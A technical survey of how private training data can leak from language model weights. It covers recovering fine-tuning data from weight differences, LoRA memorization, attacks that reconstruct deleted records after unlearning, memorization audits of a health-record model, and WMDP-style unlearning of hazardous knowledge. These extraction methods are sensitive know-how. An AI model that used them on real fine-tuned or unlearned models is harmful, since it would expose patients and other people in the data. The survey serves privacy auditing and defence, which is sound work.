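A single checkpoint mixes the effects of all its training. But many open-weight models are available as both a base model and a fine-tuned version, which was trained further on a much smaller dataset. Subtracting the base weights from the fine-tuned weights leaves only the changes from fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, counted more than 3,000 fine-tuned versions of one base model, Llama 2 7B, on the sharing site Hugging Face in July 2025. The fine-tuning data for such versions can include clinical notes or customer conversations that their owners would never publish.

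### The difference as a sum of gradients

*Editing Models with Task Arithmetic* (2022) calls this difference a task vector. If the step size stays constant, the moves of gradient descent add up to

fine-tuned weights − base weights = −step size × (sum of the gradients at every step).

An outsider can't compute this sum exactly, even with the right documents, because the training software computed each gradient at the weights the model had at that step, and only the first and last weights are public. *On Task Vectors and Gradients* (Zhou, Solombrino and colleagues, 2025) shows that if training takes a single step using the gradient over the whole dataset, the difference is exactly minus the step size times the gradient at the base weights. With more passes over the data, this becomes an approximation whose error grows with the square of the step size. *Task Vector Descent* (2026) derives the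 same kind of correction for training in small batches, where each batch shifts the weights slightly and so changes the gradient of the next.

The approximation held up fairly well in practice. On image tasks, Zhou and colleagues found that the first pass over the data contributed the largest share of the total gradient. The gradients from the first five passes also pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities to the first above 0.8 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). The theory doesn't strictly cover the Adam optimizer.

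The sum still doesn't reveal its parts, but an outsider can take documents they already have and check how well each one fits.

### Scoring candidate documents

Suppose a model has just two weights, and fine-tuning moved them from (0.20, 0.50) to (0.23, 0.54). The difference is (0.03, 0.04). For each candidate document, the outsider computes the gradient at the base weights and reverses its sign, which gives the direction in which training on that document would push the weights. The score multiplies this push by the difference, weight by weight, and adds up the results:

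score = −gradient · difference.

A match report with a push of (2, 7) scores 2 × 0.03 + 7 × 0.04 = 0.34.

| Candidate | Push on the two weights | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Match report | (2, 7) | 0.34 |
| Second report on the same match | (2, 6) | 0.30 |
| Company results | (4, 1) | 0.16 |
| Recipe | (−3, 1) | −0.05 |

The recipe scores below zero because training on it would, on balance, have moved the weights the wrong way. The two highest-scoring documents are reports on the same match. Their combined push is (4, 13), which changes the second weight too much relative to the first. The first match report and the company results together give (6, 8), exactly the direction of the difference. A good method therefore has to evaluate the selected documents as a set.

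*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents such a method. It starts with a large pool of public text and repeatedly selects the document whose gradient, added to the running total, best keeps that total pointing in the direction of the difference between the two models' weights. To save computing, it uses only the gradients of the model's last layer. For classification tasks, the fine-tuned model supplies the labels.

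In the main test, they fine-tuned GPT-2 medium on 10,000 items from AG News, a collection of news articles in four topics. They used the method to choose 1,000 passages from a pool of 10,000 Wikipedia passages, then trained a fresh copy of the base model on the selection and measured its accuracy. They ran similar tests on other classification tasks, and on Llama models fine-tuned to predict web pages from the MSMARCO collection. For the Llama models, they measured perplexity, where lower is better. A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens.

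| Fine-tuning data | Measure | Random selection | Selection by gradients | True data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News (4 topics) | accuracy | 65.6% | 80.1% | 88.3% |
| DBPedia (14 categories) | accuracy | 40.2% | 59.9% | 88.0% |
| IMDB (positive or negative reviews) | accuracy | 55.2% | 63.8% | 80.9% |
| MSMARCO, Llama 3.2 3B | perplexity | 3.3 | 2.3 | 2.0 |
| MSMARCO, Llama 3.2 1B | perplexity | 4.2 | 2.6 | 2.2 |

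Choosing the documents with the highest individual scores gave 48.0% on AG News, worse than choosing at random. Morris and colleagues think the top-scoring documents were too similar to one another, like the two match reports in the example.

The selected passages are useful substitutes for the fine-tuning data, but none is an original record, which was almost inevitable because the pool came from a different source. On MSMARCO, they were about as similar to the originals as random passages were. With the 3B model, the vocabulary overlap was 85.0% for the selection and 85.1% for random text, and the distance in meaning was 1.329 for the selection and 1.331 for random text. On AG News, the selection was slightly closer to the originals, at a distance of 1.07 compared with 1.11 for random text. In a separate check, the distance was 0.685 for a selection made up entirely of genuine records.

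The gradients also mattered less in some tests than the headline results suggest. On the smaller Llama model, picking the most predictable passages gave a perplexity of 2.63, compared with 2.61 for the full method. The pool of candidates matters a great deal. In another test on AG News, accuracy was 81.8% when the candidates came from AG News and 36.3% when they were film reviews.

The method could be more of a privacy risk if the real fine-tuning data had leaked into the pool. Morris and colleagues tested this by mixing real records with other text, and both accuracy and similarity to the real data improved as the share of real records rose from 10% to 90%. They conclude that an adversary may be able to locate the real data inside a public collection. This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because they didn't count how many real records the method picked out, and any method would pick more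 of them from a pool that contained more.

The method threatens a company's commercial secrets because a competitor could use it with public text to partly reproduce a fine-tuned model. These results show little direct danger to a patient whose notes a hospital used in fine-tuning.

### Topics and proportions

Other researchers have used weight differences to find out what kind of data went into fine-tuning. Zhong and Raghunathan look for the directions in which a layer changed most. If a layer multiplies its input a by a weight matrix, fine-tuning changes the output by

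(fine-tuned matrix − base matrix) × a.

A standard decomposition splits this matrix of differences into directions ranked by size, and the largest tend to correspond to newly learned behavior. In versions of OLMo, Qwen and Llama tuned to follow instructions, researchers found signs of training on mathematical problems, emoji use and, unexpectedly, writing prompts for the image generator Midjourney. They checked the findings against OLMo's public fine-tuning data.

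*Diff Mining* (2026) compares the two versions' predictions rather than their weights, and ranks the tokens that the fine-tuned model favors more than the base model does. *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models* (2025) describes a method for answering plain-language questions about a weight difference. The paper tests the method mainly on simple cases where one answer describes the whole change.

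Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *WARP*, estimated the proportions of different kinds of data. They fine-tuned BERT and GPT-2, two small and fairly old language models, on 5,000 examples from several categories in known proportions, and tried to recover those proportions from the weights. Checkpoints saved during fine-tuning might help with this, but developers rarely publish them. Huang and colleagues therefore made substitutes, called pseudo-checkpoints, by blending the two published versions:

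pseudo-checkpoint = (1 − α) × base weights + α × fine-tuned weights.

They used 15 values of α between 0 and 1. At α = 0.2, for example, every weight has moved a fifth of the way to its fine-tuned value. At each pseudo-checkpoint, they sampled documents from every category and scored how well each document's gradient matched the remaining difference between the pseudo-checkpoint and the fine-tuned model. They averaged the scores by category and used a small network to turn the averages into proportions.

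The weight-based method had an average error of 0.046 for BERT and 0.104 for GPT-2. An error of 0.046 means, for example, estimating a category's share at 35.4% when it was 40%. Guessing equal shares gave an error of 0.154. Counting likely members by membership inference gave 0.063 for BERT and 0.141 for GPT-2. For each model, it beat the weight-based method on two of the four datasets. Pseudo-checkpoints worked better than real ones, which gave errors of 0.074 for BERT and 0.121 for GPT-2. Huang and colleagues suggest that the real path of training is noisier than a straight line.

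Their categories were classes within a standard dataset, such as news topics or star ratings, which are easier to separate than web pages, code and books. They also needed 2,500 labeled examples from the same collection as the fine-tuning data, and to train the small network they needed 32 other models fine-tuned on known mixtures. Without that network, the errors rose to 0.086 and 0.127. Someone studying a hospital's model would probably have no labeled notes from the same hospital, and a successful estimate would reveal only a proportion, such as how much of the data came from psychiatry notes.

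### How much a small difference can hold

Developers often publish the difference by itself. The usual method, LoRA, freezes the base model and adds a product of two thin matrices to some of its weight matrices:

new matrix = W + (a/r) × BA.

Here a is a fixed scale and r, the rank, is the smaller dimension of A and B. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096 weights and a rank of 16, A and B contain 131,072 numbers between them, compared with 16.8 million in W. These numbers are stored in a small file called an adapter. Anyone who has the base model can multiply the matrices to get the full weight difference.

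*How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* measured the 2.00 bits per parameter given earlier on one model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, after 16,000 training steps. In runs of 256,000 steps on a much smaller model, adapters stored between 2.0 and 3.4 bits per parameter, depending on their rank and position. Adapters on the feed-forward layers stored 1.5 times as much as adapters of equal size on the attention layers.

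A rank-16 adapter for a model with 7 billion parameters has about 40 million parameters. At 2 bits per parameter, it could hold 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes, of data that can't be compressed. It could hold more ordinary text, which can be compressed. At the *LLMZip* rate of 0.709 bits per character, it could hold over 50,000 clinical notes of 2,000 characters each, if such notes compress as well as that paper's English sample. The true limit could be higher, because the measured capacity was still rising when training ended. The only certain upper limit is the file size, which is 80 megabytes at 16 bits per parameter.

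Normal fine-tuning seems to use very little of this capacity. The same study trained an adapter with 2.2 million parameters on 2,000 sums, three times over. Excluding what it had learned about addition in general, the adapter had stored about 193 bits specific to those sums, less than a tenth of a bit per sum.

Even when the total is low, an adapter can memorize individual secrets. The researchers also planted canaries, random strings whose memorization they could measure, as answers in invented personnel records. Some were eight-digit numbers, each containing 26.4 bits of information. The adapter stored 4.5 bits of a number that appeared once in the training set, so its chance of producing that number was about one in four million. It stored an average of 18.9 bits for numbers that appeared four times, which raised the chance to about one in 180, and 23.8 bits for 16 appearances, which raised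 it to about one in six. A patient identifier repeated at the top of every note could be at similar risk.

Supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model the correct answers, stored most of the planted information. GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that only rewards answers the model comes up with itself, stored none of it because the model rarely or never guessed the secrets.

### When the change is a deletion

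People can ask a developer to remove their data from a model, and laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation give them a right to erasure. Exact unlearning retrains the model without the data. This is very expensive for a large model, so developers more often use approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing weights until the model behaves as if it had never been trained on the data. Both methods produce a second version of the model, and the difference between the two versions depends on the records that someone wanted removed.

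A corrected model is an almost ideal reference model for measuring what the old one had memorized. The two models give ordinary sentences similar probabilities, but the old model gives a much higher probability to deleted sentences it had memorized.

Wu, Pang and colleagues (2025) showed in *Breaking the Gold Standard* that comparing two versions of a model can expose deleted data even after exact unlearning. They fine-tuned two models on several collections of text, then fine-tuned the original models again without a tenth of the items. Given the first half of each deleted news text, the old version of Phi-1.5 completed 10.1% of the texts in full. Using both versions raised this to 22.4%, while the retrained version alone completed 0.4%. For Llama 2 7B, the figure rose only from 38.4% to 43.8%. Having both versions helps less when the old model has already memorized the text well.

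*TRACE* (October 2026) removed the need to know any part of the deleted text. The researchers assumed an adversary who had the weights of both versions but no information about what was deleted. They tested six approximate methods on models of 1.1 to 13 billion parameters, using invented author profiles, news sentences and harmless biomedical text. They counted a text as recovered in full if any reconstruction contained all its words in the right order. The table gives results for author profiles and news sentences with Llama 2 7B, and for news sentences only with the smaller TinyLlama.

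| Model and access | Texts deleted | Recovered in full |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, both sets of weights | 8 | 90–96% |
| Llama 2 7B, both sets of weights | 128 | 71–74% |
| TinyLlama, both sets of weights | 8 | 51% |
| TinyLlama, token probabilities only | 8 | 28% |
| TinyLlama, both sets of weights, exact retraining | 8 | 5% |

The same search recovered between 8% and 38% of the eight texts when guided only by the old Llama model's predictions, which means that much of the information came from the difference between the two versions. This is partly because the embedding table can reveal which tokens were involved, as it did in gpt-oss. After the simplest kind of unlearning, which reverses the direction of training on the deleted texts, the only embedding rows that had changed in TinyLlama were those for the tokens in those texts.

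These conditions favored the adversary. The researchers first trained most of the models on the test texts for five passes, so the models had memorized them unusually well. The TinyLlama results in the table come from four passes. With six, recovery using both sets of weights rose from 51% to 84%. The deletions were also small and separate from any other change to the model. The results don't show how much someone could recover after a deletion from a model trained on a document only once among trillions of tokens.

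Simple defenses worked poorly. Rounding the corrected weights to 4 bits left recovery at 95%. Adding noise during unlearning made recovery harder but also made the unlearning less effective. Further fine-tuning on other texts helped only partly.

### Refusals that reveal the target

Withdrawing the old version doesn't always hide what the developer removed. In *Extracting Forgotten Prompts from Targeted Unlearned Models*, Au, Kurmanji and colleagues (September 2026) assumed an adversary who could only question the corrected model and read its answers, but who also had examples of questions the developer hadn't removed. Some unlearning methods teach a model to refuse questions about the deleted material, and an unusual refusal can reveal the subject.

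Across three methods, three models and three test collections, the attack identified the person or relationship targeted for deletion in every run. It recovered between 86% and 95% of the deleted questions, depending on the collection, but only 58% to 68% of its reconstructed questions were correct. A reconstruction counted as correct if it covered the same topic as a deleted question, even if the wording differed. The attack doesn't recover the answers, but a question alone can be sensitive. If a clinical assistant answers normally about most patients and refuses only when asked about one patient's HIV treatment, the refusal reveals a link between that patient and HIV treatment.

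The usual tests of unlearning don't detect this. In one set of runs, the models' answers shared no words with the deleted answers, a perfect score, yet the attack recovered 96% of the questions. The attack works only if the deleted person's name appears somewhere in the questions the adversary already has and the model's answers change noticeably. When the developer had deleted two people, the attack always ranked both above everyone else but sometimes misjudged how many people had been deleted.

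### Publishing a corrected model

Auditors can use the same comparisons to check a developer's work. In *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026) compared models' internal representations before and after unlearning. They found that a simple linear classifier could still extract information about the deleted data from the unlearned model. The information shared by both versions was also related to how vulnerable the model was to reconstruction. For three published unlearned models, Zhong and Raghunathan used the weight difference to detect between 36% and 95% of queries about the erased topics. Auditors need separate tests to determine whether unlearning removes hazardous knowledge.

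If the old weights are already public, releasing a corrected version can't undo the disclosure. The correction protects people in the deleted records from anyone who has only the new version, but it can make those records easier to find for someone who compares both versions than if the developer had done nothing. For example, if a hospital releases a new model the day after one patient asks for deletion, someone comparing the two versions has only one patient's records to look for.

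Exact retraining is much safer than targeted adjustment, judging by the drop from 51% to 5% in *TRACE*. A smaller model or an adapter may be cheap enough to retrain. A developer who can't afford retraining should at least combine many deletions with other training in one release. If the old model was only available through an API, the developer can withdraw it, restrict access to the stored copy, and avoid giving out token probabilities for both versions. Before release, someone should also ask the corrected model the same questions about the deleted person and about people who were never in the data, and check that the answers don't single anyone out.

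## A memorization audit of a health-record model

A hospital that tests its own model before release has an advantage over an outsider because it knows which patients were in the training data. Stibbe, Placidi and colleagues used this kind of knowledge in *Constructing and Validating Memorisation Audits for EHR Foundation Models* (November 2026) to audit a model trained on the records of 228,508 patients. They found slight memorization across the whole group, but no reliable way to recover information about a particular patient. The strength of that negative result depends mainly on the comparison groups and on the attacks they didn't try.

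The model treats a patient's history as text. Software converts diagnoses, drugs, procedures and laboratory results into tokens, puts them in chronological order, and adds tokens for the gaps between events. The model learns to predict the next token, so a doctor could give it a history and sample possible futures, for example to estimate the risk of readmission. The records come from MIMIC-IV, a collection of de-identified hospital records that researchers can use under an agreement. A sequence of clinical events can be unique to one person, so removing names doesn't make such records anonymous. The model had 49.5 million parameters and 290 million training tokens, or about six tokens per parameter, so it had far more room to memorize each token than Llama 3.1 70B.

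Auditing such a model is difficult mainly because a good one should guess private facts correctly. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a 36-year-old with tuberculosis. A model that infers tuberculosis from weight loss and a cough is working as intended, but one that predicts it from high blood pressure and knee pain because that patient's record was in the training data is leaking private information.

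### Reconstructing the next hundred tokens

Stibbe and colleagues first tested whether the model could continue a record. They chose 3,000 patients whose records were in the training data and 3,000 held-out patients whose records were not. They gave the model a stretch of each record ending at token 400, and it generated the next 100 tokens by always picking the most likely token. The score was the share of those 100 tokens that matched the real record. Because the target was always tokens 401 to 500, they could vary the prompt's length without changing what the model had to predict.

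Longer prompts gave better reconstructions for both groups. If the researchers had tested only training patients, the improvement would have looked like memorization. The difference between the groups was 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points, and it appeared only in the two later checkpoints and with prompts of 320 to 400 tokens.

A gap of 0.65 points comes to about 1,950 extra correct tokens over 3,000 patients, or less than one per patient. But a small average doesn't rule out a few bad cases. The extra tokens could be spread about equally across all the patients, or they could come from 39 patients with 50 each.

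A close reconstruction can also be harmless. In an earlier audit of another model trained on MIMIC-IV, Tonekaboni and colleagues looked at the records the model predicted best. Most were short and consisted of common laboratory tests, often with normal results.

### Prompting for a depression diagnosis

Stibbe and colleagues next tested for a sensitive fact, using 300 training patients and 300 held-out patients with a diagnosis of depression. They prompted the model with the shortest opening stretch of each patient's record that matched no other patient in the training data. This prompt represents an adversary who knows just enough to single someone out, and it omits most of the clinical clues, such as antidepressants, from which the model could infer the diagnosis. They sampled 20 continuations per patient, of up to 1,000 tokens each, and counted how many included depression. They then repeated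 the test at one checkpoint with similar patients who had no such diagnosis.

| Patients and checkpoint | Training | Held-out | Difference in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| With depression, early | 15.5% | 14.9% | +0.58 (−1.43 to +2.65) |
| With depression, best | 16.4% | 16.8% | −0.47 (−2.63 to +1.62) |
| With depression, final | 16.0% | 17.4% | −1.45 (−3.58 to +0.62) |
| Without depression, best | 11.0% | 12.0% | −1.02 (−2.68 to +0.63) |

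The "best" checkpoint is the one with the lowest loss on held-out patients. At that checkpoint, the model predicted depression 5.4 points more often for training patients who had it than for those who didn't. The difference was 4.8 points among held-out patients, whose records the model had never seen, so nearly all of the 5.4 points must come from clues in the openings of the records. An auditor without a held-out group might call the 5.4-point difference a leak.

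The test has limited power. At the best checkpoint, the interval includes an excess of 1.6 points for training patients. In addition, about a third of the patients with depression had their first depression code after token 1,000, so even an accurate copy of such a record, generated from a short prompt, could stop before the diagnosis.

Tonekaboni and colleagues found that the model predicted alcohol abuse in 31% of continuations for a 48-year-old whose prompt mentioned only a history of falls and a brief emergency visit. To check whether an individual prediction like this comes from memorization, they suggest changing personal details such as age and running the prompt again. If a small change makes the diagnosis disappear, the model may have memorized that patient. In two cases they examined, the prediction persisted at similar ages, which suggests a general pattern. They also recommend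 testing patients with rare diagnoses separately, because leaked information about a unique condition is easier to trace to one person.

### Canaries and exposure

Random secrets avoid the problem of clinical inference, because no medical knowledge can predict them. Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, developed a test using canaries, random strings that the auditor plants in the training data. The auditor chooses a format, such as "The random number is" followed by some digits, and fills in the digits at random. After training, the auditor ranks the planted number against every other number that could have filled the gap, from most to least probable according to the model. Then

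exposure = log<sub>2</sub>(number of candidates) − log<sub>2</sub>(rank).

A six-digit number has a million candidates. If the planted number ranks first, its exposure is log<sub>2</sub>(1,000,000) − log<sub>2</sub>(1), or about 20 bits, the highest possible value. If it ranks 1,000th, the exposure is about 10 bits. A number the model never saw would typically rank around the middle, with an exposure of about 1 bit. Each further bit halves the number of guesses an adversary needs when working down the list.

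A model may not generate a secret even when the secret's exposure is high. In one experiment, the planted number 281265017 ranked first among a billion candidates. But the model's most likely first digit was 0, so always picking the most likely digit would have missed it. Conversely, exposure can show a slight increase in a secret's probability when generation tests find nothing, according to *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026). An auditor should therefore report exposure and successful extraction separately, along with the number of candidates.

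Carlini and colleagues used canaries to test Smart Compose, which Google trained on users' messages to complete sentences in emails. A canary that appeared once among a billion training sequences had negligible exposure. One that appeared 10,000 times had an exposure of about 10 bits, which put it in the top thousandth of candidates but was still far too low to extract it. Planting canaries at several frequencies shows how often a secret must be repeated before a model memorizes it.

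### One random label per patient

Stibbe and colleagues trained a second model on the same records, with a random label, A or B, at the end of each. With two candidates, exposure can't exceed 1 bit, and half the labels would rank first by chance. A single label therefore reveals almost nothing, but testing 228,508 of them can reveal a very small bias.

They measured this with the AUROC, a score that many membership inference studies also use. Here, it is the chance that the model's output favors A more strongly for a random patient labeled A than for a random patient labeled B. Random guessing gives 0.5.

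| Model and checkpoint | Training patients | Held-out patients |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, early | 0.512 | 0.503 |
| Full model, best | 0.549 | 0.500 |
| Full model, final | 0.548 | 0.498 |
| Overfitted model | 1.000 | 0.500 |

The rise from 0.512 to 0.549 is small but real, with a 95% interval of 0.547 to 0.551 at the best checkpoint. Since the labels were random, clinical knowledge can't explain the rise, so the model must have retained something about particular records.

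For a single patient, this is almost useless to an adversary. On average, the model gave the correct label a probability of 50.4%. It gave one of the two labels a probability above 55% for 52,840 patients, and that label was correct for 58% of them. It gave a label more than 75% for only two patients and was wrong about one. Limited capacity doesn't seem to explain the weak recall. At 3.6 bits per parameter, the labels would take up about 0.1% of the model's capacity, although the model also had 290 million clinical tokens to learn.

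The last row of the table is the positive control. A test may find little memorization because it is insensitive, so Stibbe and colleagues deliberately overfitted a model by training it on only 1,000 patients. The test recovered nearly all of those patients' labels and still scored at chance on held-out patients. This shows that the test can detect near-total memorization, but not how well it detects intermediate levels. For example, a few hundred well-memorized patients would barely affect an average over 228,508. Canaries repeated at different frequencies, as in the Smart Compose study, would help test those intermediate levels.

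The canary result also applies only indirectly to the original model, which was trained without the labels. The two models had nearly identical losses, and their average AUROC on five clinical prediction tasks was 0.817 without canaries and 0.815 with them. It is therefore reasonable to expect similar memorization in both, but the audit didn't test this.

Random labels are also unlike the facts that need protecting. In *Secrets Everywhere*, Kouam, Boyadzhiev and Rieck (2026) studied models that predict where a person will go next. A commute is private, but it is also what such a model should learn. They compared each person's real movements with realistic alternatives drawn from people with similar habits, and in some settings up to 85% of the training trajectories showed strong signs of memorization. The memorization scores did not correlate with the exposure of random canaries. A depression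 diagnosis is likewise private and medically ordinary. A model that barely memorizes random labels might still memorize diagnoses, or the reverse.

### Choosing the comparison group

Majhi and Bagchi (2026) argue in *The Null Is the Hard Part* that inventing a measure of memorization is easy compared with working out what result it would give if the model had memorized nothing. Their experiments use image generators, but the same problem arises with models trained on health records.

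To test a whole model, they pool the training images with an equal number of held-out ones and measure how much more the model's outputs resemble the training images. They then shuffle the labels "training" and "held-out" many times and repeat the measurement. The result is a p-value, the probability of seeing so large a difference by chance:

p = (1 + number of shuffles that score at least as high) ÷ (1 + number of shuffles).

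With 199 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/200, or 0.005. The test is exact, meaning that its false-alarm rate never exceeds the chosen level, provided the training and held-out images were randomly split from the same collection. A model that memorized nothing may fit typical images better, but it should not systematically fit the training images better than the held-out ones.

An older test compares how close generated images and held-out images are to the training set. It can wrongly flag a model as copying when the model only produces very typical images. Majhi and Bagchi simulated a generator that never had access to the training data but produced unusually typical points. The older test gave it a score of −9.8, which is strong evidence of copying because the threshold is about −1.6. The shuffling test gave a p-value of 0.91, which is no evidence of copying. The older test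 also flagged 10 of 24 generators that copied essentially nothing.

Even with a correct comparison group, a difference doesn't by itself show that a model can reproduce its training data. The shuffling test still flagged 7 of the 24 generators when it measured general closeness to the training images, but none when it counted only near-duplicates. Those 7 generators depended on their training images without reproducing them. The reconstruction gap for training patients is similarly ambiguous, since a model can fit its training records slightly better than other records without being able to reproduce any of them.

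Tests of single images also went wrong, because they used the wrong comparison. Majhi and Bagchi gave Stable Diffusion the captions of 2,365 control images that it had not memorized, and checked whether each output resembled the captioned image more than it resembled random images. This wrongly flagged 596 of the controls as memorized, because an image generated from a caption tends to resemble the picture the caption describes. The fair comparison is with other images that the model hasn't memorized, each scored against the output from its own caption. With that comparison, they certified 36 of 61 known memorized images, using a procedure that keeps the expected share of false discoveries at or below 5%. Comparing a diabetic patient's predicted record with those of random patients would cause the same error in a medical audit, so the comparison should be with held-out diabetics.

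The health-record audit does well on this point because the training and held-out patients had almost the same average record length (1,269 and 1,268 tokens), and the canary labels were random by design.

### Auditing without retraining

An outside auditor usually can't plant canaries or choose whose records are held out. *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run* (Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues, 2026) describes how such an auditor can test a finished model using some items known to be in its training data and others known not to be. The test can mislead if the two groups differ for reasons unrelated to memorization. For example, if the training items are books from before 2020 and the others are books from after 2023, vocabulary alone will separate them, and a careless auditor will report a leak even if the model reveals nothing about its training data.

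Their remedy is to train a separate classifier, with no access to the audited model, to estimate the probability π that an item is a member from its content alone. The auditor then randomly discards some of the correct membership guesses, especially the easy ones. In one version, the chance of keeping a guess is

(smaller of π and 1 − π) ÷ (larger of π and 1 − π).

The auditor keeps every guess about items with π = 0.5, a quarter of the guesses at π = 0.8, and about one in a hundred at π = 0.99, so the remaining guesses provide evidence that the content alone can't explain.

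For a small GPT-2 model after 150 passes over Wikipedia text, the correction lowered the leakage estimate from 1.856 to between 0.670 and 0.758, on a scale where 0 means none detected. When the members were Enron emails and the non-members came from a different email collection, the content classifier separated them with an AUROC of about 0.98, and the corrected estimate fell to 0. That 0 means the comparison was uninformative, and the model could still have memorized many Enron emails.

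The training and held-out groups can also be too similar. Cebere and colleagues point to a collection of wildlife photographs with many near-identical frames of the same animal. If some frames go into training and others into the held-out set, a model that has memorized the animal will do well on both, and the audit will miss the memorization. A hospital would make this mistake if it put one admission in the training data and held out another from the same patient.

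An audit without retraining can establish a lower bound on how much a model leaks if the membership lists are reliable and the groups overlap enough. The bound also depends on the estimates of π, which nobody can prove correct, though other researchers can show they are wrong.

### Why output tests give a lower bound

An audit measures the success of the attacks the auditor tried, so its result is a lower bound on memorization. For instance, longer prompts extracted far more of *Beloved* from the same weights.

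An audit's result can depend just as much on which images are compared. Majhi and Bagchi tested whether Stable Diffusion 2 reproduced the particular source image for each prompt, and certified no images. Yet 1,184 of the 1,576 outputs copied some image on the list of candidates, often a layout that many training images shared. They also tried several methods of suppressing memorized images in the earlier version of Stable Diffusion. The number of certified images fell from 36 to between 0 and 11, but a simpler test for occasional copies still flagged between 9 and 22. If a test stops detecting a memorized image, that is therefore weak evidence that the image is gone from the model.

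Someone with the weights can also train the model as part of the test. Yin, Morris and colleagues (2026) did this in *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction*, using documents they already had. They gave the model the beginning of each document, sampled several endings, and used reinforcement learning to reward endings that resembled the real one. After repeated rounds, they measured how well the model reconstructed each document. They hypothesized that documents from the original training data would be easier to reconstruct.

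The test itself could teach the model the documents. To limit this risk, the adaptive method compared each generated ending with a pool containing the real ending and several decoys from other documents, and rewarded the best match. Ordinary fine-tuning on the real endings made detection progressively worse. The table compares the adaptive method's AUROC with the best result from tests that left the weights unchanged.

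| Documents and model | With further training | Best passive test |
|---|---|---|
| Book excerpts, Llama 2 7B | 0.784 | 0.736 |
| Wikipedia articles, Qwen2 7B | 0.606 | 0.543 |
| Scientific papers, OLMo 3 7B | 0.924 | 0.815 |
| AIME competition problems, Tulu 2 7B | 0.859 | 0.783 |
| Olympiad problems, Tulu 2 7B | 0.705 | 0.703 |
| Aya instruction data, Tulu 3 8B | 0.665 | 0.680 |

Further training usually revealed more, but some of these scores may be too high for the reason Cebere and colleagues give. The non-member books, papers and AIME problems were newer than the members, so the tests may partly have detected age. The Olympiad problems are a fairer test because the researchers split them into members and non-members at random. On those problems, further training only matched a passive test that used a second model for comparison, though it clearly beat the best test without one, which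 scored 0.602. The scores also measure only how well the tests detected members. The reconstructed endings became more similar to the originals, but most were far from exact copies.

Stibbe and colleagues used only passive tests, so their audit doesn't show what someone could learn by training the health-record model further. A broader set of the usual tests wouldn't settle this either. *Memorization Is Not Extraction* (Che, Xu and Yuan, 2026) proves that some leakage is undetectable by any audit based on a model's loss on the text in question.

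### What weight access adds

Researchers disagree about how much access to the weights helps with membership inference. *LeakBoost* (2026) states that tests using a model's internal values and gradients typically give stronger signals. The *Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks* (2026) argues that tests based on outputs are nearly as effective, because the best attack depends mainly on the model's loss. The second view is plausible for a passive test of one item when the tester can get exact probabilities. It doesn't cover tests that train the model further or compare its weights with another version's.

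An audit should therefore give the auditor at least as much access as the model's recipients will have. If a hospital offers only a prediction service, testing its outputs may fairly approximate what users can do. If the hospital plans to publish the weights, it should also try active reconstruction on a sample of training and held-out patients. PhysioNet, which distributes the MIMIC records, is more cautious. In its *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024), it asks researchers to treat any model derived from the records as sensitive and to share it only under the same agreement as the data. The guidelines make no exception for a model that has passed an audit, which seems right given how little a pass can prove.

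No present test can certify that a finished model contains no patient's record, or that nobody will ever extract one. The nearest thing to a certificate comes from the training method. Differential privacy adds noise during training so that one person's data can have only a limited effect on the result. For any two datasets that differ in one record, and any set of possible models,

P(result with the record) ≤ e<sup>ε</sup> × P(result without it) + δ,

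and the same holds with the two datasets swapped. Small values of ε and δ give strong protection. In the experiments of Carlini and colleagues, this was the only defense that completely eliminated the memorization of canaries, and it made the models somewhat less accurate. The guarantee limits leakage without ruling it out, and it covers single records, so a patient with many separate records gets weaker protection. A hospital also has to choose it before training, because no amount of testing can add it to a model that already exists.

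## Unlearning hazardous knowledge and testing whether it is gone

An audit for patient records looks for particular sequences of events. Removing dangerous biological knowledge from a model is a less definite task, because knowledge has no fixed wording. For example, a model may have learned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 from thousands of pages with no sentence in common. It can give the date in many phrasings, and it can infer it from other facts, such as the organization's 75th anniversary in 2023. A search for memorized text could therefore find nothing even though the model could still produce the date.

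Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, separate two tasks that are usually both called "unlearning". They use "untraining" for removing the influence of specific documents and keep "unlearning" for removing a concept or capability. For example, a patient who asks a hospital to delete a record wants untraining. Untraining one set of documents does little to remove hazardous knowledge if other documents contain the same facts.

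### Suppression and removal

Many unlearning methods make knowledge harder to get out of a model without deleting it. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a strict definition of removal. Suppose the World Health Organization dated from 1949, and a developer in that world trained a model and applied the same unlearning method. If the method removes the date, nobody could tell from the finished weights which of the two worlds they came from. In symbols,

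I(U(θ); Y) = 0,

where Y is the true answer, θ the trained weights and U(θ) the weights after unlearning. I is the mutual information, the number of bits that one quantity reveals about another. The definition covers only facts that a model can't guess from general knowledge.

Unlearning that doesn't fully remove hazardous knowledge only suppresses it, meaning the weights still contain the answer but the model seldom gives it. A jailbreak or further training can undo suppression. No developer can compute the mutual information between a real model's weights and the hazardous facts, since that would require models trained in worlds where those facts were different. Researchers instead test whether the knowledge is gone by trying to bring it back.

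### WMDP and RMU

The standard test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP, which Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) introduced in *The WMDP Benchmark*. It has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so guessing scores 25% on average. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) lists about 1,270 questions in biology, 1,990 in cybersecurity and 408 in chemistry. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions about knowledge that is closely related to dangerous knowledge or a precursor to it, and removed anything sensitive.

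Li and colleagues withheld 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. Models scored about the same on these as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning, so the public set seems to be a fair proxy. They consider a low score a sign that a model lacks the knowledge to help an attacker. A high score doesn't show that a model is dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine the facts into a plan.

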